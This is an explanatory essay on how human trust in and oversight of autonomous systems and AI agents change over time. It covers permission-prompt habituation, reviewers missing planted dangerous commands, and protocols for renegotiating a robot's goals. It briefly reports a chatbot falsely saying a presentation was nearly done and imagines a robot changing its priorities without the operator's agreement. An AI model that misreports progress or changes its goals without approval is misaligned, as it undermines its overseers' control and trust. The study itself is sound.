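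Published curves of how a crew's trust in an autonomous system changes over time are also hard to find from spaceflight simulations, in which a small crew lives sealed off for weeks or months. These simulations seem ideal for this research because the same people depend on the same machines every day and nobody can call in an engineer. Even a good curve would leave doubts about real missions because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, nobody can fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on Earth. Tests in orbit are expensive, and a collision there could set off others and fill the orbit with debris. A crew may therefore have to rely on a system that has hardly any track record in the conditions they face.

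### Months and years of working with AI

Long studies of software are somewhat easier to run, because people already use it every day. Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI's advice in four sessions over two weeks, during which the AI's performance changed. Kahr measured trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they did, and found across the thesis's studies that the two developed differently. Early experiences could lead people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time after its performance had changed.

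People also became more tolerant of the AI's errors as they got to know it. The learning view, in which trust changes in smaller steps over time, predicts this, and so does the idea that people store up goodwill. Kahr adds that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. If the AI has become worse, a forgiving user will be slow to notice.

The thesis also contains a field study, which Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) published as *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*. They interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts pointed out the system's imperfections but had still come to trust it over time. Their trust suffered from inconsistency and from frequent efforts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control.

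The experts sometimes overrode decisions that they knew, or could have known, were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. A program that estimated trust from overrides would have misjudged them, because they objected to the plan's effect on people rather than the quality of the planning. This is the best evidence here that trust can keep growing for years, but it relies on memory. People who have come to accept a system may remember their trust growing more steadily than it did. Such interviews are also likely to miss people who disliked the system enough to find other work.

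*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21 respondents in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Respondents rated the reliability of AI and the safety of their data on eight-point scales. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a companion paper on the third wave, reports an average of 4.9 for each.

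People also distinguished between purposes. In the third wave, 70% thought using AI at work was not cheating, while the same proportion thought using it for an academic thesis was. About 74% used AI for difficult problems but only 48% for complex ones. This pattern fits the third view, that people trust a system for one task and not for another. However, the answers show what people consider acceptable and how they use AI, not how far they trust it for each purpose. The study was also small and included no tests of statistical significance.

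The companion paper calls the combination of moderate ratings and daily use "a mature, calibrated trust". Moderate ratings alone cannot show that trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how good the system is. On the hardest of Hümmer and colleagues' problems, people's belief that their solution was correct exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points, which suggests that their trust was not calibrated.

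People's opinions of a system can rise without any special effort to win them over. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, found that in every condition people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. They also told it more about themselves as they felt closer to it, but the study could not show whether one caused the other. A rise like this might come from a growing record of good answers or from a growing relationship, and the two explanations will be hard to separate as long as researchers measure both together.

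### What a steady average can hide

Suppose ten operators start with trust scores of 50 out of 100. After six months, five are at 80 and five are at 20. The average is still 50, although every operator's trust has moved by 30 points. The five at 80 may now be checking the system too little, and the five at 20 may be refusing good advice.

Experiments give some reason to expect such splits. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) sorted drivers into believers, oscillators and disbelievers. The believers' trust was fairly high and rose during the experiment, while the other two groups were much like those among Guo and Yang's drone operators. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) used data from 51 people to model a supervisor's trust, with separate parameters for different clusters of people. But people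 may not stay in one cluster for months. An oscillator might become a believer, or the same person might be a believer on motorways and a disbeliever in town.

People who leave a study distort the average further. If the five operators at 20 stop using the robot and no longer answer the survey, the average rises from 50 to 80 without anyone's trust changing. The three-wave study could have this problem because some people left between waves and others joined. Daily AI users made up 11 of the 21 respondents in the first wave and 22 of the 23 in the third. If the ten lighter users had dropped out and been replaced by daily users, the share of daily users would have reached 100% without anyone changing their habits.

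Larger panels lose people too. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, is surveying AI users six times over one year, as described in *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*. Klein and Utz analyse the first four waves in *Tool or Social Actor?* and report that the number of participants fell from 617 to 485, a loss of 21%. If those who stayed rated their trust at 70 and those who left would have said 50, the true average would be about 66. The survey would then overstate trust by four points, which could be mistaken for slow growth.

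Trust can also settle at the wrong level and stay there. In their 2018 position paper, *Using Narrative to Enable Longitudinal Human-Robot Interactions*, Goodrich, Crandall and colleagues call this a "trust trap". People may come to accept whatever a robot does and so miss its failures, or they may leave it unused and so never see it succeed.

### Updates, new conditions and changing skill

When people's trust in a system has held steady for months, it is based on the system as it worked during those months, and companies keep changing their systems. The first Volvo update in Reagan and colleagues' study kept the automated steering on in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and curves. The second changed the warnings that told drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the updates but gave few details, so it took a researcher who knew the cars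 to notice the steering changes on a test drive. An ordinary owner who had learned where the steering used to drop out would have kept expecting it to drop out there.

In that case the system improved, but the driver knew it less well. The logistics experts in Kahr and colleagues' study had a similar complaint about improvements. When a planner becomes more accurate, people lose their sense of when it is likely to be wrong, which was much of what years of use had taught them. The more accurate planner may still earn more trust in the long run, as a model that counts only successes and failures would predict.

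Updates can also affect people's trust in the company behind a robot. Goodrich and colleagues describe household robots that learn both from the family they live with and from a company that pools data from many homes. They expect people to attribute intentions to the company as well as to the robot. If the robot starts behaving oddly after an update, the family may stop trusting the company's motives, and months of good service would not necessarily restore that trust.

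Conditions can change while the software stays the same. Suppose the rescue robot has earned its reputation in dry office buildings, and the service then sends it into a flooded railway tunnel. Most of its record comes from a different kind of work. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were in this position once the satellite signal was lost. People who notice such a change may lower their trust before anything goes wrong, and the learning view would not explain this drop.

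The person's own skill also changes. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, asks whether clinicians who routinely review an AI's diagnoses still develop the reasoning they would need to practise without it. He cites a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. De Jong argues that such changes may not show in a person's trust or reliance.

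If the robot's operator steers less well each month for lack of practice, leaving the robot in control becomes more sensible, because her own steering has got worse. But it also becomes more dangerous if she gets worse at spotting a bad map. Her rating of the robot could stay at 70 all year, even though the reasons for relying on it and the risk of doing so had changed considerably.

### Operation without a break

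Nearly all this evidence concerns people who return to a system repeatedly rather than people who use one continuously for a long time. Guo and Yang's drone experiment took about an hour, and the average trip in the Volvo study contributed 13 minutes of highway driving. The 200 hours of test flights are valuable, but they were spread over three years. Almost no studies seem to have collected repeated trust ratings during a single unbroken operation lasting more than a few hours.

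Researchers cannot fill this gap by extrapolating from the short curves, because conditions change over longer periods. Between sessions, people sleep, talk to colleagues and start again with a charged battery. During a twelve-hour search, the operator grows tired, the robot's camera collects dust, and a new crew takes over partway through. A tired operator may rely on the robot more without trusting it more. Hobbs and colleagues note that people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even when they don't trust it.

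### How to decide between settling and continued change

A better study would run long shifts over many months. Suppose 120 trainee firefighters each work one twelve-hour shift a month for a year with a search robot in a practice building. Engineers freeze the robot's software for half the trainees, and for the other half they install an update every three months that changes how the robot moves and reports but not its success rate. Every shift has the same mix of mapping and guiding, with one planned failure at a random time.

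Once an hour, each operator would answer three short questions about how far they would trust the robot to map a floor, to lead a person out, and to ask before changing its plan. The researchers would record every override and every time the robot yielded to or refused a request. Four times a year, operators would search the building without the robot to test whether their own skill had changed. Anyone who stopped using the robot would still get the questions, because their answers matter most for the average.

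If trust settles as the learning view predicts, each person's ratings in the group with frozen software should level off, and the planned failure should lower trust less in the twelfth month than in the first. If the ratings level off but failures keep lowering trust by the same amount, people are discounting old evidence. The relational view would gain support if individuals' trust kept changing while the robot's success rate stayed constant, and if those changes followed its concessions and refusals. If the three ratings diverged, so that operators trusted the robot more with maps and less with people, it would be a mistake to look for one overall level of trust, as Webb and Hunt's view implies. The group with updates would show whether a change that doesn't affect performance is enough to unsettle trust.

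The study would need two groups of about 60 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points between them, assuming that individuals' changes in trust over the year have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a fifth of the trainees left, as in the German panel, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would grow to nearly 12 points. The researchers would also need the manufacturer to promise not to install its own updates, a promise Reagan and colleagues did not have.

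## Does growing reliance show trust or fading attention?

A rescue robot has to ask its operator before it enters a stairwell. At half past six, she studies the camera image before approving each request. By eleven, she approves within a second and hardly looks. The log shows that she relies on the robot more, but not whether that's because she trusts it more or because her attention has faded.

She may have come to trust the robot. After thirty requests about sound stairs, she expects the next stairs to be sound too, and she has other things to do. Or she may have habituated, meaning that she pays less attention to the request because she has seen it so often. She might then say that stairs are as dangerous as ever and still approve a request to enter a collapsed staircase. Or she may value being able to search three floors at once with the robot so much that she puts up with its mistakes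 without believing they are rare.

Human factors researchers also describe complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had no repeated request to habituate to, since their display kept looking normal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks.

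### When checking pays

Checking less can be sensible. Looking at a request is worth the trouble when

q × d × L > k

where q is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the chance that the person would spot the harm, L is the loss she would avoid, and k is the cost of looking. Suppose a programmer needs five seconds to read a command, would spot any harmful one, and would lose an hour's work if she let it through. Reading pays if more than one command in 720 is harmful. A long run of harmless commands lowers her estimate of q, and once q really is below that rate, she is right to stop reading every command.

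Game theorists have studied what happens when one party can exploit the other's reduced checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can find out what the other did only by giving up some of their payoff. A cautious player checks every round and copies the partner's last move. A trusting player starts the same way but, after finding enough cooperation, checks each round with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the trusting player goes back to checking every round.

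The danger is that a partner cooperates until checks become rare and then defects. If the trusting player checks each round with probability p, catching the defection in a long game takes 1/p rounds on average, which is 4 rounds if p is 0.25 and 20 if p is 0.05. But Perret and colleagues found that when checking lowered a player's payoff, occasional checking supported more cooperation in games with a strong temptation to defect. It also helped when players sometimes defected by accident, because the trusting player missed many of the accidents and so didn't retaliate. Missing a robot's mistakes does not, however, protect a firefighter on a staircase that the robot has misjudged.

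*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to people who use AI products and developers who can save money by making them unsafe. In its main example, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds. Each round, a safe product adds 4 to the user's payoff and an unsafe one subtracts 0.8. A user who always checks drops an unsafe product after one round. A user who checks a safe product in the first three rounds and then a quarter of the time makes 4.75 checks on average instead of 10. If one developer in ten is unsafe, these payoffs imply that checking every round beats never checking only when each check subtracts less than 0.072 from the user's payoff. Occasional checking beats never checking as long as each check subtracts less than about 0.136.

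Developers respond to what users do. In simulations where the penalty for an unsafe product was smaller than the cost of making it safe, developers made safe products when checks were cheap. When checks had a medium cost, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed and became wary again. When checks were expensive, users stopped making them, developers stopped making safe products, and users then abandoned the products. Bashir and colleagues conclude that wide use of safe products requires penalties larger than the cost of safety and checks that users can afford at least occasionally. The model helps explain incentives, but it can't forecast a market because its users and developers choose from a handful of fixed strategies.

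Both models define trust as reduced monitoring. Researchers can observe this in both people and machines, but the definition counts any drop in monitoring as trust, whatever the cause. An operator who stopped checking a robot because she had three others to watch would count as trusting it more, although only k had changed. The models are still useful because they describe how people would check if earned trust were the reason. People would check less after a good record, never stop completely, and check everything again after discovering a failure. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), which presents an earlier model of this kind, suggests that people will be even more inclined to use trust in place of checking with machines, because verifying what a machine has done is likely to take more effort.

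### Longer runs and more interruptions

Some of the largest records of how people supervise an autonomous system come from Claude Code, a software-writing agent made by the AI company Anthropic. At the time of the company's first study, Claude Code asked permission for each action unless the user had chosen automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws partly on these records. It measures turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

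The median turn took about 45 seconds and changed little. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January.

Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 used it in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

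Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks heavy users' growing trust contributed, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The interruptions are evidence against simple inattention, because someone who has stopped watching doesn't know when to interrupt.

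How strongly they count depends on why people interrupted. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
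| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing information. If this share is the same at every level of experience, such interruptions rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Experienced users may also have lost another way to object, since someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt a bad action instead of refusing to approve it.

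Longer turns could also explain part of the rise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool. But if turns also get longer as people gain experience with the tool, they have more chances to interrupt each turn. Interruptions per turn could then nearly double without any increase in interruptions per action.

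The default settings may explain some of the growing reliance, as Anthropic notes. When a tool starts by asking about everything, users can only change it to ask less, so some may have been setting it up the way they had wanted from the start. The group of users also changed, since it doubled in size between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests this as one reason the longest turns later became shorter. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. This selection also distorts average trust in other long studies.

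The work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Someone might watch an agent less closely when it drafts a report than when it repairs a program, even if they trust it no more than before.

Earned trust may still be part of the explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users may also have learned that the agent often asks for help. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not ask at the right moments, so someone who waits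 for its questions could miss a mistake it made confidently.

### The same request again and again

Attention to a repeated message can fade quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is efficient, since people can read a familiar text faster. But *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn et al., 2020) describes a similar weakening in the brain's responses to repeated warnings. Three exposures give people little basis for trust, so habituation better explains such a rapid decline.

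A coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic published these figures in August to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to stress how carelessly people treat the requests.

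An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The rejected plans show that users do object when a question seems worth their attention. This fits Anthropic's study of expertise, where people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer can therefore control the agent's goal closely while approving its individual commands with little scrutiny.

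To find out what people miss, researchers need requests they know to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but earned trust would also produce a decline. Suppose a person starts with no idea how many requests are dangerous. After n harmless requests, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(n+2), which is one in 7 after five requests and one in 52 after fifty. But in a real project with an hour's work at stake, one in 52 is still far above the one in 720 at which reading is worth the time, so this person should have kept reading the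 requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study instead of on real projects, so a dangerous command put nothing of theirs at risk and they had less reason to read it. They also knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not on what. About 83% approved the dangerous command even early in the session, when they had had little time to get used to the study's requests. Either they already had a habit of approving requests without reading them, or they had never considered these requests worth reading.

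Users often cite the burden of checking when they explain their reliance. Of the 16 people recruited for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used an "Always Allow" button just to dismiss requests, and only 3 read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 problem reports to automatic approval and explains that some users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. Whether or not these people believe the agent is safe, they may accept the risk because the burden of checking (k), added up over a day, has become too high.

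For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked the agent depended on their trust in it, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. If a tool learned from the operator's behaviour at eleven o'clock to stop asking about stairs, it could make permanent something she did only because she was tired.

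The same person can also check some things closely and not others. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So someone can seem vigilant or careless depending on which check a researcher counts. Knowing about the danger did not guarantee close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and face more requests.

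### Reviewing code written by agents

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes over months instead of within a session. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that reviewers can approve or send back. Their data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects.

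Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, a gain of 14.5 percentage points. When they compared only the earlier and later halves, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, or 6.7 points. This is the same trend, but the gain is smaller because each half averages over reviews in which approval was still changing. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

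Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider this more consistent with habituation than with earned trust, because they expect a reviewer whose trust has grown to approve more code but inspect it as thoroughly as before.

That inference is doubtful, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve something. In the extreme case where approved code gets no comments and every other review gets 1.4, a rise in approval from 27.9% to 42.4% would lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments. That is almost the whole decline that Yu and colleagues found, and it would happen without anyone inspecting less carefully. Comparing comment counts separately for approved and rejected reviews would be a better test. Even a real drop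 in inspection would be consistent with earned trust, since people in the game-theoretic models inspect less once they trust a partner.

The median wait for a review after a pull request opened also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had a growing backlog and spent less time actively reading, but they measured only the total wait. A reviewer who left a request overnight and then studied it for an hour would look the same in these data as one who then approved it in ten seconds.

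The comparison with human-written code is more informative. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written requests and 30.7% of those from agents. By June, the rate for human-written requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents had risen to about 10 points above that. If reviewers had simply become more lenient or tired of reviewing, approval of human-written code should have risen too.

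However, this comparison measures change over calendar months, while the rise of 14.5 points was measured over each reviewer's own experience. Yu and colleagues could not compare the same people across the two periods, because too few of the 728 who reviewed both kinds of code had enough reviews in each period. The result suggests that agents' code or people's response to it changed, but doesn't show which.

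The agents' developers updated them during 2025, and if the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that the median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just approving smaller changes. Approval also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

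### Use that doesn't depend on accuracy

Earned trust and habituation are both ways people respond to the system. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that how people see themselves matters more. They define human agency as a person's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. They claim that people keep using AI because they feel more capable with it, and that this feeling often outweighs concern about errors.

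Researchers, mostly from Google and the research firm Gemic, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. The study ran from April to July 2025. Each participant recorded short video diaries of three notable experiences, then gave an interview of about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave a further interview online. The researchers looked for recurring themes in what people told and showed them.

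Participants described five kinds of gains: finishing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She continued to use it, partly because she credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

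Beacock and colleagues conclude that two common assumptions about trust do not fit such users. One is that people need a system to be reliable before they will use it repeatedly. The other is that trust builds gradually through good performance and falls with failures. Many participants instead had an early surge of enthusiasm that later errors barely affected.

A defender of the learning view could reply that the researchers are counting the wrong successes. If leaving a cult counts as a very heavily weighted success, Guo and Yang's model also predicts that one failed presentation will make little difference. The woman also seems to have trusted the chatbot in Lee and See's sense, because she expected it to help her even though she distrusted its accuracy. The medical student's remark is harder to reconcile with the learning view, unless he too meant only accuracy.

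The sample also favours the conclusion, because Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users and so missed people who had given up chatbots after a bad error. Even among daily users, one man often used AI to look things up but reported no gain in agency, so regular use doesn't require feeling more capable of acting. The study is also more about continued use than checking, and a person could value a chatbot highly and still verify every figure. To explain why people check less, the account needs another claim, such as that checking takes time away from the work that makes them feel capable.

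That step may be less likely with agents that act for people. A salesman in the study said he would accept a small chance of error if the impact seemed low. The impact of a wrong sentence in a draft is usually low, but the same reasoning could favour checking before running a command that deletes files or following a robot onto weak stairs. Beacock and colleagues also warn that people may feel more capable without becoming so, in which case they would be accepting errors without getting the benefit they think they are.

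### Observations that tell the explanations apart

Higher approval rates, more automatic approval, longer runs and fewer comments are consistent with all three explanations, so more of this data would not distinguish between them. Researchers need to change one factor that the explanations disagree about and measure how people's checking changes.

| Change | If trust is earned | If attention has faded | If gains outweigh errors |
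|---|---|---|---|
| The person takes a few days off | Checking stays low | Checking returns for a while | Checking stays low |
| The request looks different but means the same | Little change | Checking returns for a while | Little change |
| The stakes rise but the request looks the same | Checking rises | Little change | Checking rises if the possible loss exceeds the gain |
| The person discovers a serious failure | Checking rises until a new record builds up | Checking rises briefly | Little change if the gains are large enough |
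| The system becomes more useful but no more accurate | Little change | Little change | Checking falls |

The prediction about time off relies on a basic property of habituation. *Human Auditory Detection and Discrimination Measured with the Pupil Dilation Response*, a study of how people's pupils react to sounds, notes that habituated responses recover by themselves after a break. Trust based on a good record, by contrast, should last through a weekend. But tired people also recover after a break, so researchers would also have to change how the request looks, because a new layout can restore faded attention but won't relieve tiredness.

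Researchers can plant errors to measure how much people miss, but this may not separate trust from inattention. Someone who trusts an agent and checks one command in ten will miss about nine planted errors in ten, as an inattentive person might. The test is more informative when researchers vary the stakes or track what people do after catching an error. How often people interrupt the agent is also useful evidence, if researchers count only interruptions that correct it and measure them per action. Interviews, unlike logs, can show that someone uses a system without believing it is accurate, though people are poor at reporting their own inattention.

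A meal break is an easy way to test whether the rescue robot's operator trusts it or her attention has faded. If she studies the pictures again when she returns, she was probably tired or her attention had faded. If she still approves within a second, the commander can ask how many stairwells in a hundred she thinks the robot misjudges. An answer of one would suggest trust. If she says twenty, she has decided that covering three floors is worth the risk, and the commander may want to ask the firefighters who will use those stairs whether they agree.

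## How goals and norms are changed during operation, and who may change them

To properly change the rescue robot's goal so that the woman takes priority over the map, the team goes through five steps. Something triggers the change, one party proposes it, the parties compare how it would affect each of them, someone with authority agrees to it, and everyone who was relying on the old goal learns of the change.

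### One change, step by step

The trigger is the conflict between the goals. The robot can detect this conflict only by comparing its remaining battery charge with what both jobs need. If it set off with the woman without making this comparison, the crew would learn of the conflict at four o'clock, when the battery ran out halfway along the east wing.

The robot then proposes to guide her out now, which will take 55 minutes and leave the east wing unmapped at dawn. Without this proposal, the operator would see only a robot leaving its route. The operator may mistake that for a fault and steer it back.

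The robot and the commander each have half of the information they need to compare the effects. Suppose the robot's readings show gas building up on the third floor, and the commander knows from the engineer that the east wing may collapse before morning. Escorting the woman and mapping the wing are then both urgent. If nobody put the two facts together, the commander might approve the escort on the assumption that the robot could map the wing afterwards, when it might already have collapsed.

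The operator can steer the robot, but the commander decides whether guiding a survivor takes priority over making the map. If the operator agreed to the change alone, the commander might reverse it ten minutes later because she had promised the map to the dawn crews. The survivor would then be left on a staircase without a guide, and the robot would already have used the battery power.

The dawn crews still have to hear about it, or they may assume nobody is in the part of the building that is blank on their map.

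In an emergency, all five steps might take twenty seconds. The robot sends its proposal with the gas readings attached, the commander adds what she knows and approves it, and the operator makes a radio call.

### When a party may drop a shared goal

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the duty to tell a partner a precise form. It begins with two drivers, A and B. A leads B through town until B knows the way home, and each intends to do his part only as long as the other does. A may realise that he has no idea where B lives and speed away, or B may recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, each can suspect that it has. When A makes a turn, B may conclude that A has given up leading. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way, and drive on.

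Levesque and colleagues define two parties as jointly committed to a goal if both believe it has not yet been achieved, both want to achieve it, and both know this about each other. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

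When one party alone discovers that the goal is impossible or has already been achieved, it can no longer sensibly pursue it and takes on a new commitment to make sure its partner knows. Until then, the partner must keep working, even if it suspects that the goal is impossible. Some of that work may be wasted, but the partner can count on being told if its work is futile, and a team whose members quit at the first doubt would not last.

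Suppose the commander cancels the dawn entry at three o'clock. The map is no longer needed, so she may drop the goal of making it, but neither she nor the robot is released from the commitment until the robot knows about the cancellation. If the only passage to the east wing collapses, the robot may stop trying to map the wing, but it must report why rather than just drive back to the entrance.

The woman on the third floor does not give the robot any of these grounds for dropping the map, which is unfinished, still possible and still wanted. In a footnote on individual commitment, Levesque and colleagues say it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority, but they do not include this in their definition. The robot therefore needs the commander's agreement to set the map aside, or an exception in the original goal, such as "map every floor unless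 a survivor needs you". If the robot used the exception, the crew would still need to know.

They also assume that every message eventually gets through, which is optimistic in a building where rubble can block the radio. In a footnote, they suggest a partial remedy, which is to include an expiry time in the reason for the goal. If the commander and the robot agree that the mapping order lapses at half past five, both can tell from a clock that it has lapsed, without radio contact.

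*The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes accounts by some philosophers in which agreements between partners create obligations, and these obligations hold the group together. It is hard to see how a robot could owe anybody anything in that sense. A definition based on beliefs and goals is easier to implement in software, since a program can at least record what it has told to whom.

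Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes what happened to software without such rules. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, programs flew companies of simulated attack helicopters. One company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a long detour to avoid the vehicle.

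Tambe's team had first patched such failures one at a time, but new ones kept appearing. The researchers then gave the pilots about 300 general teamwork rules based on joint commitment, and also used these rules for transport helicopters and simulated football. According to Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991), a team that follows such rules accepts some overhead in return for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings.

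Communication accounts for much of the overhead, so Tambe's agents weigh the burden of sending a message against the risk of incoherent teamwork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the dawn crews have not heard about the east wing, and that they would lose 20 minutes if they hadn't. The expected loss from not calling is 6 minutes, so a one-minute call is worth making. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be 24 seconds and the call would not be worth making. Even a small chance justifies a call when someone could die.

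### Four arrangements for making the change

A team can organise such changes in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Mechanism | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person redirects the system | The commander sees a reason for change and gives a new order | She has to follow the robot's situation closely | She lacks what the robot has sensed, or acts too late |
| The system stops and asks | The robot finds a conflict, sends the options and waits | Time, battery, a working link and the person's attention | Nobody answers, or somebody approves without reading |
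| The system infers a changed preference | The robot treats corrections as evidence of what the person wants | Several corrections before the estimate is any good | It misreads the reason for a correction |
| Both follow terms agreed beforehand | An agreed condition comes true and triggers an agreed response | Planning before the mission | The situation falls outside the terms, or the terms are out of date |

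Inference is the least work for the operator because she does nothing extra. But suppose she steers the robot out of the collapsed offices three times because of smoke, and it infers that she cares less about offices. If it changes its ranking without telling her, she hasn't agreed to the change, so it is not a renegotiation even if the guess is right. The robot could instead ask whether it should leave the offices until last, which would give her a proposal to accept or correct.

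Terms agreed in advance suit a crew with no time to talk. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) borrows the idea of a playbook from sport. Each play has a short name that everyone has learned, which stands for a goal and a partly specified method. In American football, "Hail Mary" means that several players run far downfield for a long pass, choosing their own exact routes. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. In extreme cases, the user needed only five selections to produce a workable plan for several aircraft, because the software had information built in about what such a mission normally involves.

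*Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) treats the order as a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you." Calling a play is very quick. Adding detail takes longer, and negotiating or reviewing the plan takes longer still, though it gives the supervisor a better idea of what the subordinate will do and may improve the result. The rescue team could do this slower work at six in the evening by planning a play called "survivor found", so that at one o'clock the commander would only need to say its name. The play might tell the robot to send its position and gas readings, lead the survivor down stairs that the crew has already cleared, and warn the commander what will stay unmapped.

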